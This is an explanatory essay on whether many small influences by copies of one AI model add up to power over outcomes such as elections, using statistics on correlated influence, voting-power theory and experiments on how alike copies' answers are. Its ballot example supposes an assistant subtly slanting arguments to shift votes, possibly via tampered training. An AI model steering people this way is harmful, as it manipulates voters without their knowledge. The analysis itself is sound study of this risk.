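# Whether many small exercises of power by copies of one AI add up to a large one

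## What it means for many copies of one AI each to use a little power

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini hold millions of conversations at the same time, and most of those conversations change very little. Someone picks a different recipe, softens an email, or comes away slightly surer of an opinion. But the same trained system can produce all of these changes, so they may run in one direction, and the company that owns the system can shift them all together. Researchers in AI ethics and governance ask whether the sum counts as an exercise of power and, if so, whose. They draw on statistics, moral philosophy, and the law on harms to which many people each add a little.

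### Models, weights and copies

A *model* is a trained AI system. Its *weights*, a very large set of numbers, determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. During training, the developer's software repeatedly gives the model examples and tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly. After training, the weights are a file that a company can load onto as many computers as it can afford to run.

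A *copy* of the model, also known as an instance, is one running use of it, either a single conversation or a single agent working on a task. Copies of one model have the same weights but receive different material. One may get a tenant's lease and a question about it, and another a school essay. The software also usually picks each word partly at random, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights, and a copy ordinarily cannot see other copies' conversations.

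Copies of a model share the same weights, so a change to the weights changes every copy at once. Suppose a developer retrains a model to sound a little more doubtful about a common medicine. Once the new weights replace the old ones, every new conversation uses them. An employer who wanted the same change from 10,000 human advisers would have to persuade them separately, and some would refuse. Developers can also influence every copy without retraining, through standing instructions that the software places before each conversation.

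Copies can act alike without coordinating, that is, without communicating or taking one another's choices into account. Ten thousand copies can all recommend the same hotel because they have the same weights and received much the same question. However, a company may run several models under one assistant's name, with a small one for quick questions and a large one for hard ones, so the number of people who use an assistant is not quite the number who use any single model.

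### How many people use the largest assistants

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI. That was 200 million more than two months earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. In February the weekly figure was 900 million. OpenAI has since said that more than 100 million of these users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

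Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, a figure Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave with the October results (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The two companies count users differently. Google counts monthly users (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), so its billion includes people who open the app only once a month.

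In July 2025, when ChatGPT had somewhat over 500 million weekly users, it received more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to internal figures in Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*. If users still send as many messages each, the daily total is now around six billion. In the United States, 24% of adults use a chatbot every day, and 4% use one almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

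Much of this use goes to one product, ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, so about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT, though they may use others too. If the public were spread evenly over fifty unrelated assistants, a slant in any one of them would matter much less.

Fewer figures are available for agents, meaning copies that can take steps on a user's behalf, such as sending a message or paying for something through the user's accounts. OpenAI gave its latest user numbers at a press briefing about expanding its personal agents, but DoNews' account of the briefing doesn't include how many people use them. Rijo reports that Google is about to add agents to its search engine. Traffic on Google's API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models,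 is a rough indirect measure of agent use. The API carries nearly 32 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, which is 40% more than three months earlier. An unknown share of that traffic comes from agents, and the rest comes from translation, summaries, customer service and other business uses.

### Influence, power and three ways to use a little of it

*Influence* is any difference a copy makes to what people believe, choose or do. It can be blameless, as when a copy gives a voter the right address for a polling station. *Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against resistance, whether or not anyone uses it. A landlord who could evict a tenant has power over the tenant even if the eviction never happens. A stranger whose chance remark on a train leads somebody to change careers has had great influence but hardly any power, because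 the stranger could not have produced that result by trying. Political theorists have several rival accounts of power, and they disagree about cases roughly like this one, in which large effects occur but it is unclear whether anyone could steer them.

A copy can use a little power by answering a question in a way that slightly changes what a person believes. The answer may be wrong. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots gave American voters incorrect information about voting and also recommended candidates. A correct answer may also influence people through what it mentions first.

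A copy can also shape a choice by default or framing, without changing what the person believes about the options. When a user asks it to suggest a phone, it may list four and put one at the top. When an undecided user asks it to answer an invitation, it may draft an acceptance, which the user then sends. The form of an answer can matter as well as its content. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that people who saw an AI summary above their search results followed links to other websites less often than people who didn't. Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain the whole gap, but the finding fits a familiar pattern in which people stop at the first thing that looks sufficient.

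A copy can also act directly, by buying, hiring, ranking or filing. An agent that orders printer paper from one shop rather than another has already spent the money by the time the user hears of it. Some cases fall between acting directly and framing. When a copy ranks 300 job applications and a manager reads the top ten, the manager still chooses among those ten, but the copy has in effect rejected the applicant in eleventh place.

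These kinds of influence differ in how much human judgement comes between the copy and the outcome. A person can argue with a copy's claim, and can ask for options it left out if it occurs to them that there might be more. Once a copy has bought something, they can do little except return it. But direct actions are easier to audit, because purchases and filings leave records that can be added up. A slight change in someone's beliefs leaves no record, and the person may not notice it.

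### The ballot example

Suppose a large state puts a measure on the ballot and ten million voters ask the same assistant about it. The assistant tells no lies, but it tends to give the arguments in favour first and to word them slightly more warmly. As a result, each voter's chance of voting yes is 0.1 percentage points higher than it would have been without the conversation, for example 50.1% instead of 50%.

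No single voter could notice this, because people vote once on a measure and nobody can feel the difference between two probabilities that close together. On average, one voter in a thousand votes yes who would otherwise have voted no, and even that voter will have reasons to give, perhaps good ones. Since every nudge here points the same way, the expected total is 10,000 votes. An opinion poll would not detect the shift either. Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 American adults had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 points, fifteen times the size of the shift. A simple random poll would need close to a million respondents for a margin of 0.1 point.

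Ten million people in one state all asking one assistant about one measure would be heavier use than the United States had in 2026, though not absurdly so. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults in the survey were using chatbots to learn about the coming elections. With about 270 million adults in the country, that is a little over 20 million people, spread over every state and every chatbot. Of this group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to a 2026 report by Fingerlakes1.com, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*. That 40% would be eight or nine million people nationwide, but it rests on 427 respondents and could be off by nearly six points.

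NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one such conversation. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot would not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. In those races, voters would have few other sources to offset a slight slant in a chatbot's answers.

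Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that strengthens the user's existing leaning. If that is the usual pattern, it pushes yes voters towards yes and no voters towards no. The ballot example then does not fit, because it assumes a *common lean*, a tendency in the same direction shared by all copies of the model. Batista also pointed out that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models select sources, which makes a common lean hard for outsiders to rule out. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

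The example leaves open where the lean came from, and the votes come out the same whatever the source. The lean might be an accident of the training data that no one at the company has noticed, an executive might have asked for it, or an outsider might have tampered with the training.

### Three candidate answers

Developers have started to worry about the combined power of many copies. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues warn in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, that a model which nudges people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This worry leaves open when the combined power matters, and there are three possible answers to that question.

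The most restrictive answer is that only each copy's own effect counts. The copy that talks to one voter has no part in the next voter's conversation, and every voter remains free to read the arguments and reject them. On this view, if no single conversation is objectionable, ten million of them aren't either, even if the measure passes by 6,000 votes. People usually judge a human adviser this way, by the advice given to each person. The answer is weakest when applied to the developer, because a company that sets the weights makes one decision with an expected effect of thousands of votes. A defender of this answer has to explain why that decision should be judged only by its effect in a single conversation.

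At the other extreme is the view that the *combined effect* always counts, meaning the difference all the copies together make compared with what would have happened without them. If 10,000 shifted votes lead a state to adopt a law, the result is the same whether one large bribe or ten million small changes of emphasis shifted them. But this view is very broad. If the assistant correctly explained that the measure would raise a tax, and 10,000 people changed their votes on learning it, the combined effect would be just as large. Few people would describe that as the assistant, or its maker, exercising power over an election, at least without adding something about how the votes moved.

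The remaining answer makes the combined effect count under conditions, and the likeliest candidates are a common direction, shared control and the absence of correction. Changes to the ballot example show what each is for:

- If half the copies lean towards yes and half towards no, by the same amount and among similar voters, there is plenty of influence and almost no net change in the vote. The common direction has gone.
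- If the ten million voters consult ten million unconnected friends, who all happen to favour the measure slightly, the votes shift as before, yet no person or company could have shifted them back. What is missing is shared control.
- If a newspaper documents the slant two weeks before polling day, and voters discount what they read or the developer repairs the model, the lean was real but something corrected it in time.

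The three conditions may not all be necessary, and each may be met only in part. For example, a developer may be able in principle to retrain a model but not know that it leans to one side. A correction may reach most voters but miss those who have already mailed their ballots.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the ballot example often go wrong because people use the same words to answer different questions. One question is how large the total shift is. It depends on the number of voters, the size of each shift and how consistently the shifts go in the same direction, so someone could settle it by measurement and arithmetic without any view about politics or blame.

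The total effect can be large without amounting to power. A mistaken storm warning may keep 50,000 people away from the polls, but that does not give the forecaster power over elections. A forecaster who knew this would happen and could issue such warnings at will would have that power, even if the same number of people stayed home.

Establishing that someone had power also doesn't settle who is responsible for its use. If the lean was an accident, the developer could move the vote without knowing it, and people may hold the company responsible for failing to check rather than for rigging the vote. If an outsider planted the lean, the outsider is mainly to blame, although the developer owned the weights throughout. Voters may also share some responsibility, because they chose to ask the AI and listen to its answers.

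The developer can find the slant by examining a million answers, but a copy deciding what to do can see only its own conversation with one voter. If it declined to discuss the measure, the yes side would lose an expected one thousandth of a vote, by the example's numbers, and the voter would go without the help they had asked for. But the copy's reasoning for answering or declining is likely to recur in many of the other 9,999,999 conversations, because the same weights produce it.

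## When small influences add up and when they cancel

The 10,000 extra votes in the ballot example depend on the copies leaning the same way. Without a shared lean, their small effects mostly cancel, and what remains grows more slowly than the number of people. With one, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of people, so a lean too small to detect in a thousand conversations can outweigh random variation across ten million.

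### The ballot example worked through

Suppose first that the assistant has no lean, and that N voters each vote yes or no independently, with equal probability. About half will vote yes, but rarely exactly half. The *standard deviation* measures how far the count typically falls from half. It is the square root of the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. If a yes counts as one and a no as zero, each vote is always 0.5 away from its average, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. The variances of independent votes add up, so the whole count has a variance of 0.25N and a standard deviation of 0.5√N. With a hundred times as many voters, the typical distance from half is only ten times as large.

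If each of the N voters becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote yes, as in the ballot example, the expected number of yes votes rises by 0.001N. With a hundred times as many voters, the expected number of extra votes is also a hundred times as large.

| Voters who ask the assistant | Extra yes votes from the lean | Typical random variation in the yes count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 |
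| 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 250,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,581 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,811 |

The lean and the random variation are equal at 250,000 voters. That number is (0.5/0.001)², the square of the ratio of one vote's standard deviation to the lean, so halving the lean would quadruple the number of voters needed for the two to be equal.

With ten million voters, each of the 10,000 extra yes votes is also one fewer no vote, so the margin between the two sides changes by 20,000. Random variation is typically about 1,580 votes in the yes count, or 3,160 in the margin, so the shift is 6.3 times as large on either measure. If the race was otherwise even, the no side's chance of winning falls from one half to less than one in a billion. That probability depends on the coin-flip assumption, which is far from true of real elections, but the figure of 10,000 extra votes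 doesn't.

### Correlation and the effective number of copies

So far we have assumed that the lean is known, but usually it isn't. A model may lean towards yes on one measure and towards no on the next, so an outsider can predict only that its copies will probably err together. The correlation ρ between their errors ranges from 0 for independent copies to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose each of N copies changes some total by an uncertain amount with variance σ². The variance of the total has two parts. Each copy contributes its own σ², which makes Nσ². Each copy also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and each of these N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together, equal to ρσ². Adding the parts gives

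Variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is σ√N, as with the coins. If ρ is above zero and N is large, the bracket is close to Nρ and the standard deviation is close to Nσ√ρ, so it grows in proportion to N.

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because people from one household tend to give similar answers. They convert the correlated answers into an *effective number*, the number of independent answers whose average would vary just as much:

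Effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, reports an extreme case in which three separately generated signals had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority verdict was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent signals of the same quality would have been right 64.9%.

As N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a billion copies and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is about 100. The first 99 copies bring it to 50, and the remaining 999,999,901 add the other 50. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the ceiling for repeated answers from a single model and shows that the value of each further answer falls with the square of the number already drawn.

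A billion copies with an effective number of only 100 still influence a billion people, but their errors cancel no better than those of 100 separate advisers who each give ten million clients the same slant. If each copy's contribution were as variable as a coin-flip vote, the total would typically differ from its expected value by 50 million, compared with about 16,000 for a billion independent copies.

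Bay and Yearick connect the correlation ρ to the common lean by treating it as the spread of a hidden rate that all the answers share. For yes-or-no outcomes with an average chance s, ρ is the variance of that rate divided by s(1 − s). Fixing the question fixes the rate, and the answers then vary around it almost independently. In their data on a small model answering 500 maths problems, the correlation between answers was 0.40 across the whole set but only 0.0007 once the problem was fixed. Someone who ran many copies on one question could therefore see them vary independently and wrongly conclude that they can't share a lean.

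In the ballot example, suppose the assistant is equally likely to lean 0.1 point towards yes or 0.1 point towards no. The hidden rate is then either 50.1% or 49.9%. Dividing its variance, 0.000001, by 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.000004, which nobody would notice by comparing pairs of voters. But with ten million voters, the bracket in the variance formula equals 41, and the typical variation in the yes count rises from 1,581 votes to about 10,100.

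Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* reaches the same conclusion about human voters. Kirsch supposes that a "common belief" Z, between −1 and 1, gives every voter a chance of (1 + Z)/2 of voting yes, and that voters decide independently given Z. The common belief might come from a powerful religious group or a person who dominates the media. Kirsch proves that, with N voters, the expected margin per voter is within 1/√N of the average size of Z. In the ballot example, Z is plus or minus 0.002, so the expected margin among ten million voters is within about 3,200 votes of 20,000.

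If the common belief weakens as the electorate grows, as it might when a larger population is also more varied, the margin grows more slowly than N. If the belief weakens as fast as 1/√N, the margin again grows only as the square root of N. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask the equivalent question about teams of AI agents. If the correlation between agents stays constant as the team grows, the effective number of agents levels off. If the correlation falls like 1/N, the effective number grows in proportion to the team, and if it falls more slowly, the effective number grows more slowly than the team. Copies of one model look much more like the constant case, because they all have the same weights. But more users may bring more varied questions, so the similarity of the answers has to be measured.

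### Penrose's voting blocs

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, showed how small a bloc can control a large electorate whose other members vote independently. Suppose n voters decide by coin toss and a bloc of b voters always votes the same way. The margin among the coin-tossers averages zero, with a standard deviation of √n. The bloc loses only if the coin-tossers favor the other side by more than b votes. Its probability of winning is therefore about Φ(b/√n), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is at most x standard deviations above its average.

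With a million voters, √n is 1,000. A bloc of 1,000, one voter in a thousand, wins about 84% of the time, and a bloc of 2,000 about 98%. The bloc doesn't have to persuade anybody, because the votes of the other 998,000 or so cancel almost completely and the bloc is usually larger than the margin that is left.

A shared lean has the same effect without any committed voters. If an assistant raises a million people's chance of voting yes by 0.1 point, the expected margin moves by 2,000 votes, as much as if 2,000 people had resolved to vote yes regardless. The yes side again wins about 98% of the time. By the same conversion, the lean in the ballot example equals a bloc of 20,000 among ten million. But a bloc can pick its side after reading the question, which nobody can do with an accidental lean they don't know about.

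The formula is reliable only when there are many small voters on the other side. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) extend it to voters of unequal weight in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, but warn that it can fail when there are only a few voters. In their example, four representatives hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three can outvote the rest, so the representative with 12 votes has no more power than the one with 6, and the one with 2 has none. Similarly, if a handful of assistants with strong and opposing leans divided an electorate between them, the one with the largest share might have no more power than a smaller one.

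### The chance that one vote decides

An election has a *threshold*, a point at which one more vote changes the result. A vote affects the outcome only if it makes or breaks a tie. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) sets out Penrose's calculation of the probability that the other votes are tied. If n other voters toss coins, there are 2ⁿ equally likely combinations of votes, and the number that split evenly is the number of ways to choose n/2 yes voters out of n. Dividing the number of even splits by 2ⁿ gives the probability of a tie, which for large n is very close to √(2/(πn)).

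A single voter has a surprisingly high chance of deciding an even race, about one in 1,250 among a million voters and one in 4,000 among ten million. This is again because of the square root. Ten million coin flips usually produce a number of heads within a few thousand of half, so any particular result in that range, including a tie, is fairly likely.

One voter's chance of deciding the election falls sharply if the race leans even slightly. If each of the ten million voters has a 50.1% chance of voting yes, the level the assistant produced, a tie is 6.3 standard deviations from the expected result. One voter's chance of deciding then falls from one in 4,000 in an even race to about one in two trillion. Under these assumptions, the lean decides the election, and an additional vote for either side has practically no effect.

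But the collapse depends on knowing the voters' probabilities exactly, and nobody does before an election. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reports a lower limit, found by the philosopher Toby Ord, that avoids this assumption. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Then, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote is decisive cannot be much below one divided by the number of voters. For an electorate of ten million, that is roughly one in ten million, far less than one in 4,000 but far more than one in two trillion.

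### Real elections vary far more than coins

In an election with a million coin-flip voters, the margin would have a standard deviation of 0.1% of the votes. Large elections usually have much wider margins. The 2002 paper by Gelman and colleagues also reports that, of about 20,000 contested US House elections over a century, about 500 ended within 1,000 votes and none in a tie. In presidential voting by state from 1960 to 2000, bigger states had only slightly closer results. With coin-flip voters, a state a hundred times larger should have a percentage margin one tenth as large, but the curve that best fits the data implies one about half as large.

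Voters' choices are correlated even without AI. A recession or a scandal moves many voters at once, so the uncertainty about the result does not average out in a large electorate. For US presidential elections, Gelman and colleagues estimate that the national part of this shared variation has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. In the variance formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.0144 between voters. At that correlation, the vote share among ten million voters is as uncertain as it would be among about 69 independent voters.

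Suppose the yes share in the ballot example is equally uncertain, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 6 points. The lean still adds an expected 10,000 yes votes, but it now changes the winner only if the yes side would otherwise have finished within 0.1 point below half. The chance of that is about 0.7%, so the yes side's probability of winning rises only from 50% to 50.7%. If good polling narrowed the standard deviation to 2 points around an even split, the lean would raise the probability to 52%.

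Penrose's blocs lose influence for the same reason. In an electorate of a million with a 6-point uncertainty, 1,000 people voting together win 50.3% of the time instead of 84%. A bloc would need about 120,000 members to win 84% of the time.

The chance that a single vote decides the outcome also changes. It is now about the probability density of the yes share at one half, divided by the number of voters, so a moderate expected lead no longer reduces it to almost zero. With ten million voters and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in the yes share, the chance is about one in 1.5 million if an even split is expected. It is still one in 2.5 million if the yes side is expected to get 56%, which leaves the no side only a 16% chance of winning.

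Data from real elections fit this pattern. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-flip assumption on American and European elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/n, not as 1/√n. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The chance was one in 60 million for an average American and about one in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado.

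With this much uncertainty, adding up the individual chances works well for small shifts. Ten thousand votes, each with a one in 1.5 million chance of being decisive, give a total chance of about one in 150, the same answer as before. So small contributions still matter on average when there is a threshold, because they occasionally change the result even though they usually change nothing. Moral philosophers use this fact in arguments about contributions too small to notice. One ballot measure is also a small sample. A model with a similar lean on 150 equally uncertain measures would be expected to change the result of one of them.

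### What shrinks the total

The figure of 10,000 votes is the number of people multiplied by the average effect. The true total could be smaller for several reasons. The numbers below illustrate how much smaller, but they are not estimates.

Adding up influence by conversation can give the wrong total when the same people have several conversations. If two million voters have five conversations each about the measure, simple addition over the ten million conversations again gives 10,000 votes. But the fifth conversation will probably go over arguments the voter has already heard. If each conversation has half the effect of the one before, five have a little under twice the effect of one, and the total is 3,875 votes. If only the first has any effect, the total is 2,000. Repetition might instead make an argument more convincing, and then the total would exceed 10,000. This is one reason why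 a count of billions of daily messages is a poor guide to combined influence.

Many voters have also made up their minds, which leaves little room to shift them, an effect called saturation. Political scientists often allow for it by adding influences on a log-odds scale, where the same push moves an undecided person much more than a nearly certain one. A push that takes an undecided voter from 50% to 50.1% moves a voter at 90% by only 0.036 percentage points and a voter at 99% by 0.004. Suppose a fifth of the ten million voters are evenly undecided, two fifths are 90% sure of their side and two fifths are 99% sure. The expected total shift is then about 3,600 votes. Settled voters also behave less randomly, so the coin-flip variation drops from 1,580 votes to about 950. The lean is about a third of its former size but still almost four times the noise.

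Opposing influences offset each other. If seven million voters ask an assistant that leans towards yes by 0.1 point, and three million ask one that leans equally towards no, the net shift is 4,000 votes towards yes. A wider choice of assistants helps less if they tend to lean the same way. Suppose nine assistants share the ten million voters equally, and each is as likely to lean 0.1 point one way as the other. If all nine lean the same way, the shift is 10,000 votes. If their leans are independent, the typical net shift is about 3,300. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families, asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another, made such similar mistakes that they were worth only 2.18 independent judges. If political leans were equally correlated, the typical net shift would be about 6,800 votes. They may not be, since errors in reading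 sentences differ from leaning towards one side of a tax measure.

Correction may remove only part of the total. Suppose a newspaper exposes the slant when a quarter of the voters have already mailed their ballots. The story reaches 60% of the rest, who discount the slant exactly. This reverses 4,500 of the 10,000 extra yes votes and leaves 5,500. People may also overcorrect. If the same readers instead lean 0.1 point towards no out of annoyance, they produce 4,500 extra no votes, and the net effect is only 1,000 extra yes votes.

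Replacement is about what voters would have done without the assistant. If 60% of them would have asked another assistant or read a newspaper with the same lean, this assistant changed 4,000 votes, not 10,000. Kohli's results make replacement more plausible for AI than the number of competing companies would suggest. All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, so a user who switched models on those items would still have got a wrong answer. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

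Taking away one assistant would change only 4,000 of the 10,000 votes, because replacements with the same lean would still sway the other 6,000. Taking away everything with that lean would change all 10,000. Several assistants can therefore each make little difference alone while making a large one together.

Some effects work in the opposite direction. Voters talk to one another, and if every ten people who change their vote persuade two others, who go on to persuade more at the same rate, 10,000 changed votes become 12,500. Kirsch also considers voters who prefer to side with the majority. If that preference is weak, the expected margin still grows with √N. Above a critical strength, it grows with N, even if no outside influence pushes the voters either way. In an electorate near that critical strength, a slight lean could have an effect out of proportion to the votes it changes directly.

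In the ballot example, with one conversation per voter, the illustrative figures for saturation, opposition, exact correction and replacement together leave about 3% of the original total, or 320 votes. This product is rough because a rival assistant may be both an opposing influence and a replacement. The remaining lean is well below the coin-flip variation of 950 votes, and in an election with a 6-point uncertainty it has around a one in 4,700 chance of changing the winner. But if those percentages stay the same as the electorate grows, the lean still increases with N and the coin-flip variation with √N. The two would be equal at about 90 million voters, which is more than any American state has but fewer than vote in a presidential election.

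## How alike the choices of copies are

Whether small influences add up or cancel out depends largely on how alike the copies' choices are. Researchers can measure this by asking many copies the same question. On arbitrary questions, copies of one model sometimes all give the same answer. Different models also agree more often than they would by chance, though researchers dispute how much of that agreement comes from the questions.

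### Why copies agree and why they differ

To write an answer, a copy turns all the text it has received into a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. Copies have the same weights, so two copies that receive the same text start with the same list, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If one token has a 99% probability, nearly all copies will write it. If two tokens have 50% each, about half the copies will write each one, and their later text may diverge because each new list depends on the tokens already drawn.

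Developers can flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and copies given the same text produce almost exactly the same answer.

Training also makes copies more alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models give each number when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model spread its choices less evenly. For one small Google model choosing a number from 1 to 30, 13.5% of the probability would have had to move to make the spread even before tuning, and 96.6% after tuning. When Ansari began the model's reply with the word "Answer", the tuned version gave 17 almost every time. The probabilities were already this lopsided before any number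 was drawn, so the random draws did not cause the pattern. Hardware also made little difference, since the most likely number was the same on two different machines in 96% of comparisons.

In everyday use, copies differ mainly because they receive different text. Users word their questions differently, and some products add notes from a user's earlier conversations. A copy with tools may read a web page or run a program and get a result that no other copy has. Businesses that build on a model add their own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which make copies within one product more alike but can make copies in different products less alike.

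### Forty copies asked for a number

In November 2026, 40 fresh copies of one Claude model were each asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and all 40 answered 37. *The Same Dice* reports the full test, which covered eight groups of 40, on Artificial Wasteland, a website built by copies of Claude. Artificial Wasteland recorded its predictions before starting and published every answer, but it tested only one model on one night.

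| Instruction to the group | Most common answers | Different numbers from 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37 (40 copies) | 1 |
| Give the answer most others will give | 42 (37 copies), 50 (3) | 2 |
| Give an answer few others will give | 60 (18 copies), 76 (5) | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that the copies' surroundings are shared | 58 and 86 (9 copies each), 61 (6) | 14 |
| Few others, with a private token | None more than twice | 32 |
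| Few others, with a name | None more than three times | 35 |
| Few others, with a shuffled list | None more than three times | 31 |
| Few others, with tools allowed | None more than four times | 33 |

Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give about 33 different numbers, so the copies with something private did about as well as dice. Most copies that had nothing private and were trying to differ looked for a source of randomness and found a session identifier in their surroundings. They each worked out a number from it by hand, but the identifier was the same for all of them, and 18 arrived at 60.

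Agreement also depended on the question. In the group told just to answer, all 40 copies named October as a month and 39 named Lisbon as a city, but 22 chose the letter K, 17 chose M and one chose Q. Two copies picked at random from that group would name the same letter about 47% of the time. All 40 chose the same project from the twelve that the website was running. One explained that it could finish and check that project in one night. This is a sensible reason, but if every copy follows it, nobody works on the other eleven projects.

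People have favorite numbers too, though they agree much less than the copies do. Artificial Wasteland cites a YouGov survey in which a third of 2,241 British adults chose seven when asked for a number from 1 to 10. All 40 copies chose seven. The preference for 37 may also come from human writing. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), an earlier study of models choosing numbers, cites an informal survey of 200,000 people in which 37 was among the favorites. But other models have other favorites. In Ansari's tuned models, the most common top choice between 1 and 100 was 42.

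The closest academic test is *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which asked people and 16 models open-ended questions, such as naming a city, and measured how often two independent answers matched. When matching earned a reward, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing earned the reward, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. For comparison, two copies from Artificial Wasteland's third group would give the same number about 22% of the time.

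In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature, pairing different models, and giving copies different personas each reduced agreement. Copies also differed more when told to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. But even at extreme temperatures, the models were still worse than people at giving different answers.

### Correlation without coordination

The 40 copies that chose the number 37 gave correlated answers, but they were not coordinating, because nobody had asked them to consider one another. The copies told to match did coordinate, even though they could not communicate, and 37 of them chose the number 42 instead. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish correlation from coordination in the same way, by comparing how often answers match with and without a reward for matching.

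The copies that met at 60 show that copies' choices can stay correlated even when they try to avoid it. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains why with a proof about identical agents. If two agents follow the same rule and see the same things, any reason for one to switch is also a reason for the other, so they switch together. To choose differently, they need something that differs between them, such as private random numbers.

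Giving copies different labels may not be enough to make them choose differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents that had to choose different targets. Even after one became the "Leader" and another the "Follower", they kept choosing the same target after every collision, because neither label was tied to a particular target.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told copies that they were playing against the same model. This often helped in two-player games that reward matching. In games that reward differing, several smaller models came close to the worst possible result, although two commercial models did well. The smaller models also did much worse in teams, particularly with three actions to choose from instead of two. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that longer reasoning did not help models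 match one another and sometimes made them worse at it.

In the ballot example, the copies could move the vote like a bloc without any of them knowing that the others exist. They would exchange no messages, so an investigator would find none, and cutting off communication would not help. Giving each copy its own random numbers would not help either. That can vary an arbitrary choice, such as picking a number from 1 to 100, but it doesn't remove a lean that the copies share.

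### Groups of copies that interact

Some agents see one another's choices, and a single copy's preference can then be a poor guide to what the group will do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. According to Quadir's university account of the study, the agents were never told they belonged to a group.

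All the agents in a group used the same model. To study groups of up to a million, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word with each possible memory, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words.

Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes produced one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. Single agents running Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favor "gay". Smaller groups showed no reversal. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same preferences in all four models, but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his".

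In a small group, a few lucky early matches can spread one word to everyone before the other word spreads. In a large group, these accidents average out, and the result depends on how the model typically responds to what it remembers. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In the standard version of the game, where an agent's bias does not change with its memory, interaction can only strengthen an existing preference. The reversals of preference therefore seem to come from the way the models respond to recent encounters.

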